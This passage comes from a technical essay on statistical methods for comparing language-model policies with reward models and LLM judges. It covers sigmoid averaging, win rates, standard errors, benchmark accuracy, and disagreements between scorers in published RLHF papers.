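To limit that effect in the PRO experiments, Song and colleagues passed each score through the sigmoid function before averaging. Their evaluation model, an open-source reward model separate from the one used in training, occasionally gave extreme scores. The sigmoid turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which they report on a scale of 0 to 100.

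The sigmoid compresses differences at the extremes. A rise in score from 0 to 1 adds 23 points on the 100-point scale, while a rise from 4 to 5 adds only one. The size of a gain therefore depends on how far the response's score is from zero, and training never fixed the zero point. The sigmoid of a single score is the predicted probability of beating a hypothetical response that scores zero, so PRO's 55.35 is not a win rate.

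A win rate measures how often each policy's response scores higher than the other's on the same prompt. To reduce noise, *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* counts a comparison as a tie if sigmoid(r1 − r2) lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Since log(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2, this means the scores differ by less than about 0.2. Any offset shared by the two scores cancels, and one extreme score can change the result for only one prompt. However, a win rate ignores the size of each win, so a gap of 0.3 counts as much as a gap of 4.

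These methods can disagree about which policy is better. Suppose policy A beats policy B by 4 points on one prompt and loses by 0.5 on each of four others. The mean difference is (4 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/5 = +0.4, which favours A. But A wins on only one prompt in five, and none of the gaps is small enough to be a tie, so its win rate is 20%. The sigmoid means depend on the absolute scores. The table assumes that B has the same score on every prompt and varies that score:

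| B's score on each prompt | Mean difference, A − B | A's sigmoid mean | B's sigmoid mean | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.4 | 23.7 | 11.9 | 20% |
| 0 | +0.4 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 20% |
| 2 | +0.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 20% |

The responses and the gaps between their scores are the same in every row, and only the offset changes. Yet the sigmoid mean is higher for A in the first row and for B in the others. Applying the sigmoid to each difference instead of each score would remove this dependence on the offset. The average is then the predicted probability that people prefer A's response, which is 49.8% in all three rows. This average still limits the effect of extreme scores, but it relies on good calibration.

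The mean is the better guide if B gave dangerous advice on the prompt with the 4-point gap and A didn't, because that prompt should then count for more. The win rate is more reliable if the gap arose because the scorer overrated an odd response. Researchers should therefore report both and read the responses to the prompts with the largest gaps.

Win rates also depend on how a paper counts ties. On 1,000 HH prompts, PIT's revision beat the original response in 46.3% of cases, lost in 32.3% and tied in 21.4%. The win rate is 46.3% if ties count as failures, 57.0% if each counts as half a win, and 58.9% if they are left out. The number of ties depends on how widely the scorer's scores are spread. If every score doubled, pairs with a gap between 0.1 and 0.2 would no longer be ties.

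With more than two policies, researchers sometimes convert the comparisons into Elo ratings, which come from chess and give each policy one number. The PIT experiments produced 11 versions of the response to each of 1,000 prompts and compared every pair, for 55,000 comparisons in total. The original responses were rated 921 and the best revisions 1,036, which gives the revisions an expected win rate of about 66%. The ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. After reshuffling, PIT always stayed ahead of Self-Refine, but the ranking of the rounds within each method could change. The 55,000 comparisons also contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons would, because they all come from 11,000 scores.

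### How much of a difference is chance

Even with the right summary, a difference between two models' scores may come from the choice of prompts or from random variation in the responses. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. Let d_i be A's score minus B's on prompt i, and d̄ the mean of these differences. The paired standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

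SE = √[ Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ],

95% interval = d̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

For the five prompts above, the standard error is 0.9 and the interval runs from about −1.4 to +2.2. Five prompts are too few for the formula to be accurate, but the data clearly can't establish which policy has the higher mean. If the same pattern held across the 4,664 HH test prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.026 and the interval would be 0.35 to 0.45. A's win rate would still be 20%, give or take about one percentage point. Both results would be statistically significant but favour different policies, so a larger sample doesn't determine whether to use the mean or the win rate.

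The calculation uses the differences because some prompts yield high or low scores for both policies. Miller gives the general relation

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation,

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two mean scores, and the correlation is between the policies' scores on the same prompts. If the two standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Pairing is especially useful with reward models because it removes the prompt offsets completely.

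*Adversarial Preference Optimization* doesn't report standard errors. Its method's smallest gain on RM-All is 0.041 points. With 4,664 prompts, that gain is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the paired differences is below about 1.4, a figure the paper doesn't give. Larger gains are less likely to be due to chance. The paper also compares 18 policies, or 153 pairs. If all the policies were equally good, about eight pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level on average.

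Win rates are easier to check, because a reader can calculate the interval from the published wins, losses and number of prompts. Each prompt counts as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie or −1 for a loss, and the same formula applies. On 1,000 prompts at temperature 1, PIT's lead of 3.7 points over Self-Refine has an interval of about −1.8 to +9.2, so it could be due to chance. Its lead of 14.0 points over the original responses is much less likely to be due to chance, because the interval is about 8.6 to 19.4.

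Researchers can plan the number of prompts in advance. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive, they need about

n = 7.85 × s² / δ²

prompts, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With s = 1.8, as in the example, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 2,500 prompts. With only 100 prompts, the smallest difference they could detect this reliably is about 0.5.

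Sampling several responses to each prompt also helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers. In paired comparisons on many benchmarks, the noise in the answers was typically larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest difference between two typical models that an unpaired test could detect was about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. These benchmarks mostly mark answers right or wrong, so the benefit for reward scores may differ. If random variation in the responses causes two-thirds of the variance, averaging four responses per prompt would halve the total variance.

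The researcher should average the scores for each prompt first and then calculate the standard error across prompts. Treating four responses to one prompt as four independent observations underestimates the standard error. Related prompts, such as several turns of the same conversation, cause a similar problem. Miller recommends calculating the error across groups of related questions, which raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on a reading test with several questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

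The same paper uses a null test, which is easy to adapt to reward models. The researcher samples two sets of responses from one policy and compares them as if they came from different policies. The true difference is zero, so over many repetitions about 95% of the intervals should include zero. If far fewer do, the standard error is too small.

Even a correct interval applies only to the two finished policies. Training the same policy again with a different random seed could give a different score, so showing that one training method is better than another requires several runs of each. The interval also leaves out the scorer's own errors, which adding more prompts would not remove.

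### What a paper needs to report

For readers to check a comparison, a paper should report:

- the test prompts, including any filtering by length or topic;
- the sampling temperature, the limit on response length and the number of responses per prompt;
- the exact scorer, its input template and length limit, and the share of each policy's inputs that exceeded the limit;
- the summary used, with the share of ties if it is a win rate;
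- the paired difference, its standard error and the number of prompts.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* describes its test prompts and how it trained its scorers, but doesn't give the sampling temperature for the test responses. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* gives the scorer, the temperature, the tie band and the number of prompts.

The most useful addition would be the individual scores, with one row per prompt and one column per policy. For all 18 policies in the 2023 comparison and both scorers, that is about 168,000 numbers, which fit in a small file. Readers could then calculate any of these summaries, and its standard error, for any pair of policies.

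## How closely the scores follow human judgement

A scorer learns from human choices, and it agrees with people more often than chance on pairs it has never seen. RM-Test, for example, gives the higher score to the response people preferred in 72% of HH test pairs, so it is wrong on more than one pair in four. Comparing two policies over hundreds or thousands of prompts averages out the errors that are unrelated to which policy wrote the response, but not those that favour one of the policies.

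### Noise and bias

Suppose people would prefer policy A's response to policy B's on 60% of prompts, and the scorer picks the response people prefer 72% of the time, whichever policy wrote it. By the scorer's count, A then wins on

0.60 × 0.72 + 0.40 × 0.28 = 54.4%

of prompts. The first product covers the prompts where A is better and the scorer is right, and the second covers those where B is better and the scorer is wrong. A still comes out ahead, but its margin over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 4.4.

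Smaller margins take more prompts to tell from chance. With n prompts, the 95% interval for a win rate near 50% extends about 98/√n points to either side, which is 10 points for about 100 prompts and 4.4 points for about 500. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of either size takes roughly twice as many prompts. A score from this scorer is therefore worth about a fifth of a human label. If RM-Test made only this kind of error, its scores on the 4,664 HH test prompts would be worth about 930 human labels, far more than the 100 prompts on which Cheng and colleagues had people compare responses.

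Now suppose the scorer is right on 85% of the prompts where A is better but only 55% of those where B is better, and that people prefer A on just 45% of prompts. A's measured win rate is

0.45 × 0.85 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 63%.

The worse policy now appears to win comfortably. The scorer is still right on 68.5% of these prompts, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the error. Increasing the sample to 10,000 prompts would narrow the interval to about 62% to 64% but wouldn't correct the error.

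Both cases follow from one formula. Let w be the true win rate of A, a_A and a_B the scorer's accuracy on prompts where A or B is better, and a the average of these two accuracies. Then

measured win rate = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5) + (a_A − a_B)/2.

The middle term is the true margin, reduced by noise. The last term is bias, which does not shrink with the true margin. With an average accuracy of 72%, a gap of nine points between a_A and a_B is enough to reverse a true win rate of 60%. Such a gap can arise if the scorer overrates a feature that one policy tends to produce, such as long answers.

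### How often people agree with each other

An accuracy of 72% is better than it sounds, because people also disagree about some of these pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. Because of such disagreement, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for older human preference test sets at 60% to 70%.

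RM-Test is above that range, and it agrees with the HH labels more often than Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers. This doesn't mean that it judges better than a person. If a single annotator labels each pair, the label sometimes differs from what most annotators would say. Suppose each annotator sides with the majority with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability

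q² + (1 − q)²,

while a scorer that always made the majority's choice would match a single label with probability q. Agreement of 63% gives a q of about 0.755. A perfect scorer would therefore reach 75.5%, or somewhat less if people agree more on some pairs than on others. By this estimate, RM-Test is already close to the limit. But the 63% comes from comparing two different groups, and crowd workers may agree with each other more often. With the 72.6% agreement of OpenAI's labellers, the limit would be about 84%.

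Recent work suggests that reward models still have some room to improve on HH. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH and measured how well the scores separated chosen from rejected responses, using ROC-AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All ten scored below 0.74. The best result rose to 0.84 when the reward models also received four measured features: the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. This gain suggests that the text-only models had missed some regularities in the annotators' choices. ROC-AUC is a different measure from preference accuracy, so these figures can't be compared directly with RM-Test's 72%.

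Errors are also more common on some pairs than on others. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH, changing only the order of the data, and averaged the models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on the opposite label. Wang and colleagues then sorted the validation pairs by this average and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of the pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps.

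Many of a scorer's apparent errors are therefore on pairs where the two responses are about equally good, or where the human label may be wrong. Errors on near-ties do little harm to a comparison. The evidence for mistaken labels is weaker, since GPT-4 and the reward models could share a preference that the annotators didn't have.

### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

Preference accuracy measures agreement on single pairs of responses. A researcher who wants to know which policy is best needs agreement on the ranking of policies, which can be much higher or lower. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of policies and checks whether the scorer and the human judges put the two in the same order:

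tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If people rank four policies A, B, C, D and the scorer ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of agreement in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 models. They ran reward models and LLM judges on the same pairs, calculated how often each evaluator agreed with the human vote, excluding ties, and compared its ranking of the 20 models with the human ranking.

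They also tested how useful the reward models were for training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored the responses. They turned each reward model's scores into preference pairs and used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on them. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies, and those votes determined each copy's rating. The original Llama model, without DPO training, was rated 1,178.

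| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy on pairs | Kendall's tau | Rating of the policy trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 67.7% | 0.86 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 67.3% | 0.88 | – |
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1,216 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 0.91 | – |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Reward model | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1,204 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1,189 |
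| NaiveVerbosityModel | Length baseline | 59.8% | 0.29 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1,173 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy in the table, not far above chance, yet it ranks 175 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as people do. NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer responses, is three points more accurate on single pairs of responses but gets 67 pairs of models in the wrong order. The Skywork model's errors apparently have little to do with which model wrote the response, so they mostly cancel over the roughly 1,600 comparisons in which each model appears. NaiveVerbosityModel's errors consistently favour the models that write more, so they do not cancel.

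Results on smaller sets of prompts support this explanation. On the 2,564 maths prompts, tau for the Skywork model fell to 0.60, while for the more accurate Athene-RM-70B it fell only to 0.78. A noisier scorer's agreement with human judgement should fall more when there are fewer comparisons to average, although the Skywork model may also be worse at judging maths.

When the reward models were used for training, however, accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted the trained policies' ratings, and tau had almost no correlation with them. For example, the Skywork model ranked the 20 models well but produced a policy no better than the untrained one, while InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked them poorly but produced one of the best policies. Training relies on comparisons between responses from the same policy, so being able to tell different models' responses apart helps little. A scorer has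 to compare different policies, and tau measures that ability more directly.

Even so, these 20 models are an easy test for a scorer, because they range from Starling-LM-7B to GPT-4o. Researchers usually compare policies trained from the same model by slightly different methods, and the nine trained policies are closer to that situation. The best and worst of the nine are 44 rating points apart, so on the usual Elo scale people would prefer the best one's response in about 56% of comparisons. An unbiased scorer with 72% accuracy would put this figure at 52.8% and would need about 1,250 prompts to distinguish it from chance. A difference of six percentage points between a_A and a_B would be enough to reverse the order of the two policies.

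Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measures and the ratings of the trained policies. With only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also tried many combinations of measures and prompt categories, so the highest correlations are probably partly due to chance.

### GPT-4, a scorer and people on the same responses

*Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* uses an OpenAssistant reward model with 304 million parameters, GPT-4 and people as evaluators on the same task. Before using the reward model and GPT-4 this way, the team checked both against known labels. On HH, GPT-4 agreed with the labels 71.5% of the time and the reward model 69.1%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the reward model agreed 69.1% of the time and GPT-4 68.0%. Each GPT-4 figure is based on 128 examples and has a standard error of about four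 points, which is larger than either difference, so the reward model did about as well as GPT-4 by this measure.

The team dropped the scorer for the synthetic data, where it had agreed with the labels only 49.2% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 84.4% for GPT-4. For each pair in this data, a language model had written one response that met every requirement in the instructions, such as putting part of the answer in HTML, and another that missed some of them. The scorer had not been trained on pairs of this kind. Without the check against known labels, the team could not have detected the problem from the scores and win rates, which would have looked normal.

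The table shows how closely the evaluators agreed on HH prompts. Each figure is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the responses named first.

| Comparison | GPT-4, 128 prompts | Scorer, 1,000 prompts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own responses against preferred HH replies | +54.7 | +50.2 | – |
| PIT revisions against the policy's own responses | +28.1 | +14.0 | – |
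| Self-Refine revisions against the policy's own responses | +43.8 | +8.9 | – |
| PIT against Self-Refine | −3.9 | +3.7 | +23.5 |

GPT-4 and the scorer disagreed about whether PIT or Self-Refine was better, so the team asked people, who preferred PIT. The paper concludes that the scorer follows human preferences more closely than GPT-4 does, but one comparison is weak support for this. With 128 prompts, the interval around GPT-4's result runs from about −19 to +12, and the scorer's lead for PIT could also be chance, so the two evaluators may not have disagreed. The human percentages, 47.06% wins and 23.53% losses, are exactly 8/17 and 4/17, which suggests the human sample was small too.

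The third row gives better evidence of a real disagreement. The interval for Self-Refine's lead is about 30 to 57 points with GPT-4 as the evaluator and about 4 to 14 with the scorer. Noise can't explain this difference, because the two evaluators are about equally accurate on HH and should shrink a true lead by similar amounts, as they seem to do in the first row. At least one of them must be biased for or against Self-Refine's revisions. GPT-4 is a likely candidate, because it tends to favour detailed answers and Self-Refine tends to add detail. The scorer might also be biased towards PIT, which learned from the same preference data. Human judgements could have shown which evaluator was biased, but people compared only PIT with Self-Refine.

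### What the newer benchmarks measure

Lambert and colleagues introduced RewardBench in 2024 as the first general benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and accuracy is the share of items on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Most items have a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. Among the open models the team tested, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored highest, with 89.0%. It averaged 74.3% on the older human preference sets that the team tested separately, and only 60.6% on the Chatbot Arena votes. The same reward model's accuracy can therefore vary widely depending on who or what decided which response was better.

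High RewardBench scores also stopped indicating that a reward model was useful. Among the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used for training, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that people rated lower.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and not previously released, which reduces the risk that a reward model was trained on them. In five of the six parts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

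The team also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. In one experiment, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses that a single policy had written to prompts from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. In another experiment, the team trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Without this match, even reward models with top scores often failed to improve the policy.

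The best-of-16 result is more relevant to evaluation, because the reward model only judges responses and doesn't change the policy. It is good evidence that a high benchmark score reflects a general ability to recognise better responses. But most of the seven tests have objectively right answers, and the benchmark mainly checks correctness instead of using human votes. The correlation of 0.87 gives little evidence about whether a scorer agrees with people on matters of taste or treats two policies evenly.

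### Reward models and LLM judges

Both benchmarks also include LLM judges. On the Chatbot Arena votes in 2024, the best judges were slightly more accurate than the best reward model and ranked the 20 models slightly better. On RewardBench 2 in 2025, a reward model with eight billion parameters came first, ahead of much larger general models:

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
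|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Maths | 77.6% | 89.8% | 74.9% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Gemini's large lead in maths is probably because it can work through a problem before deciding, whereas a standard reward model must score a response in a single pass. The reward model did better on safety and on staying on topic, where recognising familiar patterns of good and bad responses may be enough. Developers have since released stronger general models, so the gap on this benchmark may have closed or reversed. The two kinds of evaluator are close enough that the type of prompt matters more than the choice between them.

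Reward models are still clearly cheaper to run than judges. A reward model only has to produce a number, while a judge typically reads long instructions and two responses, then writes an explanation before its verdict. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of scores as policies are added. For the 18 policies in the 2023 case, a reward model makes 18 passes per prompt, while a judge that compares every pair makes 153, or 306 if it sees each pair in both orders. A judge that graded each response separately would also need only 18 passes, but it would have to write an assessment in each one. In 2023, the PIT team used 128 examples with GPT-4 and 1,000 with the reward model, citing cost and speed.

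A scorer's results are also easier to repeat, because its scores don't vary from run to run and a team can keep a copy of an open model's weights. A judge's verdict can change with random sampling, the order of the responses and the wording of its instructions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests judges on RewardBench 2, therefore shuffles the four responses and reports an average over three runs. In the Chatbot Arena comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a tau of 0.88 with one set of instructions (the figure in the table above) and 0.72 with another. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each judge and reported the better one, so their results slightly overstate how well the judges do.

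However, a repeatable scorer is not necessarily accurate, because one that wrongly prefers a response will do so every time. The "ties" part of RewardBench 2 tests for a mild form of this problem with questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same, and both well above a wrong answer. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give clearly different scores to equally good answers. In all four reward models it tested, grouping similar scores and treating them as equal gave a better balance between recognising real differences and ignoring meaningless ones. The tie band in the PIT experiments similarly treats small score differences as ties when calculating win rates. Without it, a scorer that slightly prefers one policy's phrasing could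 give that policy many wins on prompts where the responses are equally good.

### Reward models as evaluation metrics

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have built automatic measures of text quality, or metrics, for decades, and many of the newer ones are language models trained on human ratings. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models are essentially the same thing, since both take generated text and return a score meant to match human judgement. They differ mainly in use, as developers use metrics to monitor a model's quality and reward models to provide a signal for training it. A held-out reward model is then a metric built with the methods of reward modelling.

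The two fields have little contact. In a citation analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. He argues that reward model researchers therefore overlook useful tools, and tests this on a benchmark in which a model has to say which of two translations people rated higher. Its creators had called for more sophisticated methods for the difficult pairs, without trying any existing translation metric. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters:

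| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The old metric was best for translations into Chinese and about equal to the best for German, but clearly worse for translations into English. This supports the modest claim that a small specialised metric can beat a large general model on the task it was built for, and is worth including as a baseline.

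In a second test, Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles, using the same instructions that human raters had received. No model's answers correlated above 0.50 with the human ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model trained on such ratings. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed with each other on only 73%. The two models were about 70% and 74% accurate, so they would have agreed on only about 60% of the summaries if their errors were independent. Mistaken human labels could explain some of the extra agreement, since two models that were both right would both differ from a wrong label. But the models probably also share errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

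Researchers who use a reward model as a metric should test it as one before relying on it. BLEURT's developers, for example, entered the translation metric in a shared task that compares metrics with human ratings before other researchers assessed it as a reward model. A scorer of chat responses should likewise be checked against human comparisons on the kinds of prompts and policies it will be used for, with results for both single pairs and rankings. Reward models are often tested only on a general benchmark before use.

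Gehrmann also points out that a metric usually measures one well-defined quality, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, while a reward model combines many, including when an assistant should refuse. This limits what general benchmarks can do, because developers choose different refusal policies for different products, and two reward models can disagree for that reason without either being inaccurate. RM-Test learned such choices from Anthropic's annotators. If a team has other rules for its assistant, RM-Test could give low scores to the responses the team wants, even if it predicts the HH labels as well as any model can.

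## What it means when two scorers disagree

When two scorers rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, at most one of them matches human preferences on that pair, and you can't tell from the scores alone which one does, if either. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* reports scores from both RM-All and RM-Test for 18 policies, so readers can see where two closely related scorers disagree and whether the disagreement affects the paper's conclusions.

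Most of the policies start from Alpaca or from Alpaca2, the team's instruction-following version of LLaMA-2. The team trained each with rejection sampling, RRHF and DPO, once using RM-Base and once using the paper's method, APO, which also updates the training reward model. The team also fine-tuned both models directly on GPT-4's answers to the HH prompts used for RM-Base, producing two policies called Golden. The remaining policies are Alpaca, Alpaca2, LLaMA-2 without fine-tuning, and Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat.

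| Policy | RM-All score | Rank on RM-All | RM-Test score | Rank on RM-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 2.801 | 1 | 1.961 | 2 |
| Alpaca2-APO-DPO | 2.633 | 2 | 2.085 | 1 |
| Alpaca-APO-DPO | 2.614 | 3 | 1.916 | 4 |
| Alpaca2-DPO | 2.445 | 4 | 1.921 | 3 |
| Alpaca-DPO | 2.345 | 5 | 1.842 | 5 |
| Alpaca2-Golden | 2.310 | 6 | 1.696 | 8 |
| Alpaca2-APO-RRHF | 2.302 | 7 | 1.813 | 6 |
| Alpaca2-RRHF | 2.201 | 8 | 1.746 | 7 |
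| Alpaca-Golden | 2.179 | 9 | 1.670 | 9 |

The other nine policies have the same rank on both scorers. The scorers put 149 of the 153 pairs of policies in the same order and four in opposite orders. The paper doesn't report Kendall's tau, but these counts give (149 − 4)/153, or about 0.95.

Many of the pairs are easy to rank because the two policies' scores are far apart. On RM-All, 127 pairs differ by more than 0.17, and the scorers agree on the order of every one. The four pairs they rank in opposite orders are all among the 26 closer pairs, for which tau is only 0.69.

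In the paper, LLaMA-2-Chat's RM-All score of 2.801 has an unexplained asterisk. It may mark the model as outside the main comparison, since Meta trained it on additional preference data.

### The four reversals

| First policy | Second policy | First minus second, RM-All | First minus second, RM-Test | Both gaps are significant if the standard deviation is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat | Alpaca2-APO-DPO | +0.168 | −0.124 | 4.3 |
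| Alpaca2-Golden | Alpaca2-RRHF | +0.109 | −0.050 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca2-Golden | Alpaca2-APO-RRHF | +0.008 | −0.117 | 0.28 |
| Alpaca-APO-DPO | Alpaca2-DPO | +0.169 | −0.005 | 0.17 |

The last column gives the largest standard deviation of the per-prompt differences at which the smaller of the two gaps would still be significant, calculated from the formula for the paired standard error with 4,664 prompts. The paper doesn't report the actual standard deviations, but 0.17 and 0.28 would be very small for responses from two different policies. So in the last two rows, the two policies are probably tied on one scorer and clearly different on the other. The LLaMA-2-Chat reversal is the least likely to be due to the choice of prompts.

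The reversals don't affect the paper's main claim, because the APO version of each method has the higher score in all six comparisons on both scorers. They do affect a secondary claim. Cheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's answers are more useful in APO than in direct fine-tuning, on the grounds that RRHF and DPO reach higher average scores than the Golden policies. The DPO policies do so on both scorers, but the RRHF policies do so only when the starting model is Alpaca2 and the scorer is RM-Test. In the other three combinations of starting model and scorer, the Golden policy scores higher than both RRHF policies.

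### Does RM-All favour text like GPT-4's?

Unlike RM-Test, RM-All trained on GPT-4-LLM. GPT-4 probably wrote most of the preferred answers in that dataset, so RM-All may have learned to reward features of GPT-4's style, such as length and detail, even when they don't improve an answer. Alpaca2-Golden learned to imitate GPT-4's answers, so its responses probably have some of the same features.

As a rough check, the table uses the published averages to express each policy's gain over its starting model on RM-Test as a percentage of its gain on RM-All. A low percentage means that the policy's gain is relatively larger on RM-All. Using gains removes the scorers' different offsets, and any difference in scale multiplies every percentage by the same factor.

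| Training | Starting from Alpaca | Starting from Alpaca2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 94% | 78% |
| Rejection sampling with APO | 90% | 79% |
| RRHF | 88% | 81% |
| RRHF with APO | 84% | 80% |
| DPO | 84% | 79% |
| DPO with APO | 73% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers | 80% | 68% |

Alpaca2-Golden's gain on RM-Test is 68% of its gain on RM-All. This percentage is clearly lower than those of the other Alpaca2 policies, as expected if RM-All favours GPT-4's style. Alpaca-Golden gives weaker support, because its percentage is lower than five of the other six in its column. The exception, Alpaca-APO-DPO, was also indirectly exposed to GPT-4, because its training reward model had learned to score GPT-4's answers above Alpaca's. But Alpaca2-APO-DPO had the same kind of exposure, and its percentage isn't unusually low. LLaMA-2-Chat has no known link to GPT-4's answers, yet its gain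 over plain LLaMA-2 on RM-Test is also 68% of its gain on RM-All. RM-All may therefore favour long or polished answers in general.

Refusals could also explain the result. Where GPT-4 requests failed, the team usually substituted one of three prepared refusals. When GPT-4 replied with a bare refusal, the team asked it "why?" to get a reason. Alpaca2-Golden may have learned to refuse politely and explain why, and the two scorers may score such refusals differently.

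Scores for individual prompts could separate these explanations, but average scores can't. If refusals are responsible, the scorers should differ mainly on the harmlessness prompts. If style is responsible, they should also differ on ordinary questions, probably more for longer answers. A direct test would be to train one scorer on HH and GPT-4-LLM and another on HH and WebGPT comparisons. If only the scorer trained on GPT-4-LLM ranked Alpaca2-Golden above Alpaca2-RRHF, GPT-4's ratings would be the likely cause.

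### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement on 149 pairs might seem to confirm those rankings. It confirms less than it appears to, because the two scorers can make the same mistakes. Suppose both are on the same scale, and write their average scores for a policy as

score 1 = q + s + e₁

score 2 = q + s + e₂,

where q is the quality of the policy's responses as people would judge it, s is an error that both scorers make, and e₁ and e₂ are errors particular to each. The difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂. The shared error cancels, so comparing the scorers can't detect it, however large it is.

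RM-Test and RM-All share a base model, training settings and the HH pairs, so s could be large. If the HH annotators tended to choose confident answers even when they were wrong, both scorers would probably overrate a confident policy. Their remaining differences come mainly from the extra preference sets, or what Zeng and colleagues call reward drift, and from chance in training.

An evaluator that has less in common with the scorers is a better check. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* also gives win rates against Alpaca2 for the six Alpaca2 policies trained with a reward model:

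| Policy | RM-All | RM-Test | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca2-APO-DPO | 2.633 | 2.085 | 74.22% | 14.87% | 10.91% | +59.4 |
| Alpaca2-DPO | 2.445 | 1.921 | 68.86% | 14.90% | 16.24% | +54.0 |
| Alpaca2-APO-RRHF | 2.302 | 1.813 | 69.64% | 9.53% | 20.83% | +60.1 |
| Alpaca2-RRHF | 2.201 | 1.746 | 62.77% | 10.22% | 27.01% | +52.6 |
| Alpaca2-APO, rejection sampling | 1.623 | 1.267 | 36.43% | 21.40% | 42.17% | +15.0 |
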